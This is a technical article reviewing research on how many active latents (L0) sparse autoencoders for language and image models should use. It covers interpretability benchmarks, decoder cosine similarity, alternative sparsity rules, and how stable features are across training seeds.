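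High L0 values give better scores on TPP but not on SCR, a closely related test. In SCR, the tester trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier partly learns gender. The tester then removes the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced sample. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on the right distinction reaches 95%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The reconstruction effect should raise SCR scores too, so it cannot explain why the two tests give different results.

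#### Rankings change with L0

The best design also depends on L0. Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that smaller, nested parts of the dictionary can reconstruct the activations on their own. They did best on five of the eight tests at L0 values between about 40 and 200 but were often no better than other designs above 200. ReLU SAEs did worst on most tests but had the best single-latent probing scores at L0 values above 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs over a range of L0 values, because someone who compares them at only one value could mistake a difference in sparsity for a better design.

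The tests that rely on labelled concepts gave quite different patterns on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. The L0 ranges in the table therefore apply mainly to one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

### The decline in other studies

Wang and colleagues repeated many of these tests on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, covering five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Automated interpretability scores were again highest at the lower L0 values and fell gradually as L0 rose, so the trend is not limited to one model.

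Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues used the same kind of score on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025). TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at an L0 of 128 scored lower than those trained at 32. But their own SAE, trained for every L0 up to 128, scored almost the same at 128 as at 32.

Their training objective explains how this is possible. For every j from 1 to 128, the loss includes the reconstruction error using only the top j latents on each token:

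L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₂₈) / 128

where L_j is the error with j latents. An ordinary TopK SAE minimises only L₁₂₈, so its top few latents need not make sense without the rest. With the average, the first latents have to give a good reconstruction on their own, and each later latent has to improve it. In practice, including only every eighth j worked just as well.

The SAE uses the same dictionary at L0 values of 32 and 128, with a different cutoff. At 128, a latent also fires on tokens where it ranks 33rd to 128th, usually more weakly. The nearly equal scores suggest that these extra activations fit the existing descriptions, although the test samples mostly strong activations and includes weak ones mainly by chance.

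An ordinary SAE cannot switch budgets as easily. When Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 128 and then reduced it to 32, many more latents almost stopped firing than in their own SAE. At an L0 of 128, most latents in their SAE fired less often than those in an ordinary one. Firing frequencies must sum to 128 in both, so a minority of latents in their SAE must fire more often. An average score that weights all latents equally favors this distribution.

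These results come from one layer of one model, and Balagansky and colleagues note that they did no tests with human readers. Still, the results are direct evidence that L0 can rise from 32 to 128 without lowering the automated score.

#### CE-Bench and its L0 penalty

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score SAEs without a language model as judge. Their benchmark has 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. One story in a pair might describe an extremely powerful computer, and the other a useless device that cannot calculate. For each pair, they average every latent's value over each story and compute two numbers:

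- The contrastive score C is the largest difference between the two stories for any latent.
- The independence score I is the largest deviation of any latent's combined value for the pair from its average over all pairs.

Gulko and colleagues report that interpretability fell as L0 rose in their early experiments. They then built that relationship into the final score:

score = C + I − 0.25 × S

S stands for "sparsity", their name for L0, so a larger S means more active latents. They chose the factor 0.25 to maximise agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores. Adding the penalty raised the rank correlation with SAEBench from 0.55 to 0.71. They report this improvement on the same 48 SAEs they used for the comparison, so 0.71 probably overstates the agreement on new SAEs.

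The penalty is therefore partly responsible for the downward slope in Gulko and colleagues' published plots of the final score against L0. The penalty helps because SAEBench's own scores tend to fall as L0 rises. CE-Bench adds little independent evidence for this decline beyond the early experiments, which they mention without giving numbers.

The unpenalised score is also flawed, because each half depends on a single latent out of as many as 65,000 and doesn't measure the rest of the dictionary. Gulko and colleagues also describe rescaling the values before taking the maximum. This rescaling would normally limit the values to 1, but their worked example has a C of 109 and an I of 196.

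#### A decline that arithmetic can produce

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) give the clearest figures in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, though for image models. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image models, using one activation vector per image, so k is the number of active latents per image. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is high when the images that activate a latent are similar to each other. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the average score fell every time k doubled, in all six combinations of model and dataset.

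They also measured class purity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A latent's purity is the share of its activating images that belong to its most common class. This also fell as k rose, but much of the fall could be unavoidable. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class. At k = 32, the average latent fires on about 195 of them, so at most 50/195, or 26%, can come from one class. The table compares this limit with the measured averages:

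| k | Images activating an average latent | Highest possible purity at that frequency | Measured, supervised ViT | Measured, CLIP | Measured, SigLIP2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 195 | 26% | 24% | 22% | 29% |
| 64 | 391 | 13% | 13% | 15% | 24% |
| 128 | 781 | 6% | 7% | 10% | 19% |

The measured averages can exceed the limit because latents that fire less often than average can be purer. For the supervised model, purity halves each time k doubles, as the limit does. A latent for "dogs" would have low purity by this measure because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, but it could still be interpretable. The fall in purity therefore shows that latents cover more classes at a higher k, but it doesn't show that they become incoherent.

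### Better latents at the same L0

Jacquier and colleagues tested whether L0 determines interpretability by adding a penalty to TopK training without changing k. If it did, SAEs with the same L0 and width would score about the same. TopK training doesn't push down the value of a latent that narrowly misses the top k, so the latent can respond moderately to many unrelated images as long as others outrank it. One of their penalties pushes these unselected values towards zero. It applies only to latents that are selected for at least one other image in the batch, because penalising the rest would make them more likely to go dead.

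The alternative penalty is the ratio of the sum of the values to their Euclidean length. The square of this ratio is roughly the number of latents with relatively large values. For four latents with equal values, the square is 4. If the values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to about 1.6, although L0 is still 4. The penalty therefore concentrates the code in fewer latents without changing L0.

The penalty on unselected values raised the average monosemanticity score in all 18 settings. These are the results for three of them, with the supervised image model on ImageNet:

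| k | Ordinary TopK | With penalty on unselected values | With ratio penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

Reconstruction was about as good as before or slightly better. The gains were much smaller on the other two image models, and for SigLIP2 on ImageNet the ratio penalty made almost no difference. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, an SAE with the penalty on unselected values scored higher at k = 64 than an ordinary one did at k = 32, so the penalty helped more than halving L0. The penalised SAEs still scored lower as k rose. The comparison did not include language models.

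#### Ensembles

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines eight SAEs into one large dictionary. In naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones. Both methods use the active latents from all eight SAEs, so the ensemble's L0 is the sum of their individual L0s.

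They compared both ensembles with a single expanded SAE of the same total width, trained to match the L0 of the boosted ensemble. Here are the automated interpretability scores, averaged over five runs:

| SAE | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expanded | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| Naive bagging | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Boosting | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

Gadgil and colleagues report that the ensembles scored higher than the expanded SAEs and at least about as well as the individual SAEs. They conclude that the combined L0 is not a reliable guide to interpretability. But in their table, naive bagging scored slightly lower than the expanded SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and boosting tied with the expanded SAE on Pythia-160M.

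The bagging result was almost guaranteed, because joining eight SAEs doesn't change any latent's description or where it fires. The average score over all latents is therefore the average of the eight separate scores, even though the combined L0 is about eight times higher. This confirms that the test doesn't account for how many latents a reader has to consider on each token. It doesn't show that a single SAE can safely have a very high L0.

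The SCR test did show a drawback when Gadgil and colleagues ran it on ensembles for a smaller model, Pythia-70M, with four pairs of professions. Naive bagging scored lowest on all four. For professors and nurses it scored 0.021, compared with 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.066 for boosting. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging produces many similar gender latents, so removing 20 leaves others in place. Each of these latents could have an excellent description even though the ensemble is redundant.

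Boosting is better evidence that L0 alone does not determine interpretability, because the expanded SAE had a similar L0 and the same width. The difference in score was 0.15 on GELU-1L, a one-layer model, and at most 0.01 on the two larger models. The expanded SAE scored 0.714 on GELU-1L. If the scoring used SAEBench's 14 windows, a judge that always answered "none" would get the same score, 10/14.

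### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

A well-described latent may still be useless for changing what a model writes. Wang and colleagues compared how interpretable latents were with how well they steered the model across their 90 SAEs. They steered each model with one latent at a time while it answered an instruction. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Average scores were very low, between 0.13 and 0.17 depending on the model.

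For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the one with the better interpretability score also had the better steering score. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, which means that about 65% of pairs agreed. Among SAEs with similar L0 values, the results were:

| L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs that agree, approximately | p-value |
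| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

Only the agreement at an L0 of 50 is clearly better than chance. The negative values at 520 and 820 could easily be due to chance, since each row has only 15 SAEs. The rows also mix three language models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between the models. Nothing in the table supports using the interpretability score to choose an SAE for steering at a high L0.

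The average τ within these groups is 0.17, compared with 0.30 overall. Part of the overall association may therefore arise because SAEs with lower L0 do better on both tests.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. The average steering score on Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.13 to 0.33, though they tried several selections and kept the best for each SAE, which probably inflates the gain. The gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (τ = −0.07), which they take as a sign that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering latents. But they measured the gain as a percentage, which tends to be larger for SAEs that start with a low steering score. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so interpretability could still correlate positively with the final score.

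### Random models and sampling noise

An interpretability score is hard to trust if SAEs trained on a network with random weights also score well. Following an earlier study by Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They trained one set on the final model and another on the same network with its random starting weights.

The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher automated interpretability scores than those for the random network. A likely reason is that activations in a random network still depend on the input token, so a latent can respond to one word and be easy to describe. A good score is therefore evidence that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but not that the language model learned to represent or use that pattern.

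This weakens the case for a low L0, because a sparse SAE could score well if its latents track individual words, which are easier to describe than abstract concepts. However, Heap's comparison and this one only concern how high the scores are. To find out whether scores fall as L0 rises because of something the model learned, researchers would have to compare how steeply they fall for trained and random models.

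The tests with labelled concepts distinguished the two models much better. On sparse probing and SCR, the finished model's SAEs did far better than the random model's, which were close to or worse than the raw activations. TPP instead gave the random model's SAEs higher scores. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because the classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy. The result is still a reason for caution about TPP's higher scores at L0 values above 400, since SAEs can score high on TPP even when the model has learned nothing.

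Principal component analysis (PCA) is at the other extreme. It represents each activation vector with as many components as the vector has dimensions, which makes its reconstruction perfect. Nearly all of the components are nonzero, so its L0 on Gemma 2 2B is about 2,300. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope latents were much more interpretable than the PCA components. This supports the view that a completely dense code is hard to describe, but PCA also forces its directions to be perpendicular, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of L0.

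Small differences between SAEs may be noise. With 14 windows per latent, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone. Averaging over 1,000 latents reduces this to 0.003, but Wang and colleagues averaged over only 100, which leaves 0.011. Real differences between latents add to this error. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse probing scores varied little across designs, widths and L0 values.

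The decline recurs across five SAE designs and three language models, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. However, the success rate of guessing changes with L0, which could cause the decline because it affects every SAE in the same direction. Reporting the best score achievable by always giving the same answer, on the same windows at each L0, would show how much of the decline remains after accounting for guessing.

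## Choosing L0 for a given model

Because interpretability tests disagree about the best L0, people who train SAEs have mostly followed convention. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right value from the SAE's decoder directions. For the two language models they tried, their estimate is about 200, higher than the L0 of most published SAEs.

### What published SAEs use

| SAEs | Language model | Width | L0 | Year |
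| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public SAE analysed by Ayonrinde and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 25,000 | 65 | 2024 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | About 16,000 and up | Several per layer and site, such as 59 | 2024 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | About 16,000 to 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 | 2025 |
| Qwen3 suite by He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | About 16,000 and 65,000 | Targets of 80 and 160 | 2026 |

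The same L0 values recur in research on SAE training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0s of 80 and 160 on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. An L0 of 80 is about 10% of the activation dimension in Pythia-160M but 2% in Qwen3-8B, so they evidently did not adjust L0 for each model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined every SAE with a known L0 that was listed in both Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of public SAEs, and SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. They found that most had an L0 below 100 and concluded that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

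The sample shows which L0 values are common, but the conclusion also depends on knowing the right L0 for each SAE. Counting individual SAEs gives large suites more weight. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs in Gemma Scope, with several sparsity levels for each layer and site, so a single suite can add many low L0 values to the count without anyone having recommended them.

### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

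The proposed estimate uses a measure called decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or c_dec. For an SAE with m latents,

c_dec = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of latents with i < j. There are m(m − 1)/2 such pairs, so c_dec is the average absolute cosine similarity between two decoder directions. It requires no text and no labels.

Suppose an SAE has three latents, for "dog", "cat" and "tax law", and the features they represent are perpendicular. If each latent contains only its own feature, all three cosines are zero and so is c_dec. Now suppose that the SAE has no latent for a fourth perpendicular feature, "animals", and mixes it into the other three. The directions still have length 1, and their components along "animals" are 0.3 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and −0.2 for "tax law". The cosine of each pair is the product of these components:

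| Pair | Cosine | Absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and cat | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Dog and tax law | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cat and tax law | −0.06 | 0.06 |

So c_dec is 0.21/3 = 0.07. Without the absolute values, the average would be −0.01, because positive and negative mixing would nearly cancel.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that c_dec rises above zero if a dictionary starts with perpendicular features and at least two latents take on some of the same extra feature. Mixing increases on both sides of the correct L0, so c_dec should be lowest near it. In their toy model with 50 features, c_dec averaged over five training runs was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forces the features to overlap.

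The proof does not work in reverse, because c_dec can be low even when the directions are wrong. If only one latent contains the extra feature, every cosine stays at zero. Rotation is a more serious problem. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the true axes and the axes turned by 45° both have a c_dec of zero, because each pair is perpendicular.

In language models the baseline is also above zero. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0166. Adding a component of 0.1 along one shared feature to every latent raises this to about 0.0185, while a component of 0.2 raises it to about 0.040. The measure therefore rises much more with heavy mixing than with slight mixing. Its value alone means little, and comparisons make sense only between SAEs of the same width on the same activations.

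### Sweeps on two language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained three SAEs at each of a range of L0 values, each on 500 million tokens of the Pile. They also measured sparse probing performance on Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks.

In Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. In Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but stayed almost flat over a long range of higher values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore rely on the elbow, the point where the curve turns from flat to steep as L0 falls. The elbow was near an L0 of 200 in both models, and sparse probing performance also peaked there.

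On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK SAEs had their lowest c_dec at an L0 of about 200 and the JumpReLU SAEs at about 250 to 300. The overall L0 estimate for the layer is 200 to 250.

The agreement between c_dec and probing is useful because c_dec depends only on the decoder directions, while probing depends on when latents fire and how strongly. If c_dec rose at low L0 because of something unrelated to latent quality, there would be no obvious reason for probing performance to drop there too.

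However, the evidence comes from models with similar dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048, so an L0 of 200 is about 9% of the dimension in one and 10% in the other. The sweeps therefore can't show whether the best L0 is roughly fixed or grows with the dimension. For a model with 8,000 dimensions, an L0 of either 200 or 800 would be defensible.

SAEBench recommends a lower range of 50 to 150, based largely on the same layer. That range is a compromise across tests, some of which do not detect mixed directions. SAEBench's probing test also uses a single latent per concept, whereas the layer 12 sweep allowed 16. For someone who cares mainly about clean directions, 200 to 250 is better supported on this layer. The support for using 200 to 250 as a standard for every SAE on Neuronpedia is much weaker, because Neuronpedia covers other models, layers and widths.

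#### Limits of the measure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some c_dec curves have broad minima, so the measure is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding an exact optimum. They also note that it agrees imperfectly with probing results, particularly at high L0. They tested only a few layers because each point on a curve requires training a new SAE, and they considered only features that follow the linear representation hypothesis.

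They recommend using c_dec together with other evaluations where these exist. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to probe for and few other ways to notice that L0 is too low.

### A procedure for choosing L0

These results support the following procedure:

1. Fix the layer, the width, the type of SAE and the training data, since changing any of them can change the best L0.
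2. Train SAEs at widely spaced L0 values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800.
3. Calculate c_dec for each and find the elbow. If the curve has a long flat stretch, its lowest point may be the result of noise.
4. Train a few more SAEs around the elbow and compare their sparse probing scores, if labelled concepts are available.
5. Train the final SAE with an L0 that starts above the chosen value and comes down to it, since toy SAEs that started too low did not fully recover.

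If the elbow is hard to locate, an L0 slightly above it is safer than one slightly below, because too low an L0 did more damage in the toy experiments.

An L0 chosen from a sweep at one width may not suit another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their toy SAE 25 latents for 50 features, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for the full-width SAE. An SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B should therefore probably have a lower L0 than one with 65,000, but nobody has measured how much lower.

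Calculating c_dec takes little compute compared with training. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, and the full table of cosines takes about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bytes per entry. With a million latents, the table would take about 4 terabytes, so a program would have to compute it in blocks or sample pairs at random.

#### Using less data for the sweep

Training six or more SAEs takes a lot of compute, but running the sweep on less data may be enough for the probing step. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activation vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, single-latent probing scores were similar at all four sizes.

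The learned directions changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder both matched the same latent in the 500-million version, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE, 2% of latents matched at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Since c_dec depends entirely on the directions, its elbow could move between short and long runs, but Ghosh and colleagues did not measure this.

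For SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, the L0 that a given penalty strength produces also depends on the amount of training data. For one ReLU SAE in the study, L0 was 1,400 after training on 5 million vectors and 1,290 after 500 million. A penalty chosen in a short run may therefore give a lower L0 than intended in a longer final run.

### Tuning L0 during training

Adjusting L0 while a single SAE trains would avoid the sweep altogether. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this with BatchTopK SAEs, where the trainer can change the limit at any time. Every 100 training steps, their program changes L0 slightly, waits for the next evaluation, and estimates the slope of the curve:

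slope ≈ (new c_dec − old c_dec) / (change in L0)

If L0 goes from 300 to 298 and c_dec falls from 0.0250 to 0.0249, the slope is −0.0001/−2 = 0.00005. A positive slope means c_dec is still falling as L0 falls, so the program lowers L0 further. Each value of c_dec is an average over the last ten training steps, and Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the size of the next change in L0.

The method worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models. The starting L0, the learning rate and the limits on each change all strongly affected the outcome.

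Much of the difficulty comes from the shape of the c_dec curve, which is nearly flat just above the correct L0. Random fluctuations can therefore easily reverse the sign of the measured slope. In the example, a fluctuation of 0.0002 would be twice the change the program must detect. The directions also take many steps to adapt to a new L0, so by the time c_dec starts to rise, the program may already have lowered L0 far below the elbow, which can cause lasting damage to the SAE.

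Chanin and Garriga-Alonso bias the estimated slope by 10% of its size to keep L0 moving down through the flat stretch. Their printed formula subtracts this amount, but gradient descent moves opposite to the slope, so subtracting would nudge L0 up. Adding the bias would produce the downward drift they describe, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

### Matching the length of the input

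Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, propose a different rule, which chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. It starts from Pythagoras's theorem. If the active directions are perpendicular and have length 1, then

‖x‖² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + …

The code z then has the same length as the activation vector x. In superposition the directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the two lengths should be approximately equal. Their method, called top-AFA, works as follows:

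1. Subtract a bias from the activation vector and measure its length.
2. Compute the pre-activations and set the negative ones to zero.
3. Multiply each value by the length of its decoder direction, and sort the results from largest to smallest.
4. Keep latents from the top of the list until the combined length is as close as possible to the length of the input.

If the input has length 5 and the sorted values are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the combined lengths of the first one to five values are 4, 4.47, 4.90, 5 and 5.10. The rule keeps four latents because their combined length matches the input's. Training also adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two lengths, weighted by a coefficient λ.

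#### Weaknesses of the rule

Combined length is weak evidence of the number of features, since one latent with a value of 5 has the same combined length as 100 latents with values of 0.5. The rule would identify the right number if the encoder already produced the right values, but training does not favor a few large values over many small ones.

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two lengths, but it is too loose to help here. Their SAEs have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so the upper limit on the length of the code exists only if every cosine between directions is below 1/12,287, or about 0.00008. By the Welch bound, the largest cosine in a dictionary of that size must be at least 0.035. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the lengths are close, though they may still be on typical inputs, where small overlaps of opposite sign tend to cancel.

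#### The resulting L0

Lee and colleagues compared their rule with TopK and BatchTopK on three layers of GPT-2. These are some of the results for layer 6:

| Method | Setting | L0 | Normalised error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | k = 32 | 32 | 0.065 |
| TopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.026 |
| TopK | k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.00017 |
| Top-AFA | λ = 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA | λ = 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
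| Top-AFA | λ = 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| Top-AFA | λ = 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |

The recommended λ of 1/32 gave L0s of 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 on the three layers. That is about 17% of the dictionary and more than two and a half times the number of dimensions in the activations. At that L0, an almost perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the latents are right. On layer 6, TopK reached practically the same error with half as many active latents.

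The rule also still requires tuning λ. On layer 6, raising λ from 1/128 to 1/16 increased L0 from 315 to 2,344. At an L0 of 315, the error was twice that of a TopK SAE with only 32 active latents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on λ and say they cannot explain why 1/32 works best. They did not test whether the latents were interpretable, so the results are not evidence that GPT-2 has 2,000 features active at once.

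### Whether a language model has a true L0

In a toy model, the true L0 is well defined because the experimenter switches each feature on or off. The procedure for language models assumes that they have a similarly well-defined L0, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Features may fade out gradually instead of being on or off. Suppose the feature ranked r on a token has a strength of 10/r. Ten features then have a strength of at least 1, twenty at least 0.5, and a hundred at least 0.1. The number of features present depends on how weak a feature can be and still count. An SAE can find a sensible cutoff for such data, but the activations alone do not determine one.

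#### Features that are not single directions

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent some concepts as points on a circle rather than as single directions. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle. An SAE could use seven latents, one pointing to each day, with one active at a time. It could also use four latents, for left, right, up and down, with two active for most days. Both can reconstruct every day exactly. The first has a lower L0, but that doesn't show that the language model itself represents each day with a single feature.

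#### Different optima for different latents

Even if there is a correct firing frequency for each latent, an SAE can have the right L0 without matching those frequencies. For example, if one latent should fire on 10% of tokens and another on 2%, an SAE in which both fire on 6% has the correct L0, but both latents are wrong. The mixed results at an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B may be an example of this.

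In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer, the thresholds of different latents spread further apart as L0 rose, which is consistent with this explanation. The two types of SAE also had their lowest c_dec at different L0 values, which should not happen if the optimum depended only on the language model. The estimate of 200 to 250 is therefore better understood as a good setting for particular SAEs than as a count of the features in Gemma 2 2B.

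#### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

If a language model had one correct dictionary and training reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. The paper paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

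SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss patterns that another SAE of the same design finds.

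Paulo and Belrose found that raising k reduced the share of latents common to TopK SAEs trained from different random starts. This fits the explanation that at high L0 many dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, and the random start determines which one training finds. But if a true L0 lay within the range they tested, we might expect agreement to peak there, and they report only a decline.

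One explanation is that every value of k tested was too high for that layer. Another is that SAEs with too low an L0 learn the same wrong latents, because they mix features according to the same correlations in the data. Training SAEs with several seeds at each L0 on a toy model would help distinguish these explanations, since the experimenter could check whether the shared latents are correct.

Agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds depends on more than L0. Paulo and Belrose found that it rose with longer training, fell with greater width, and was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

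#### Stable subspaces

Later work suggests that the disagreement is less arbitrary than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each latent how likely a similar one was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The latents that were unlikely to reappear were concentrated in subspaces with relatively few dimensions, and these subspaces did reappear. The SAEs found the same subspaces but divided them into different directions, like the two sets of axes that cover the same plane in the rotation example.

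Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which the true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. In language models, each unstable latent had little effect on its own.

The number of active latents depends on the choice of directions within a subspace, as in the rotation example. If training cannot determine the directions in part of the activation space, it cannot determine how many features are active there either. The count could still be meaningful for the stable latents, and reporting L0 separately for stable and unstable latents would show how much of the total this ambiguity affects.
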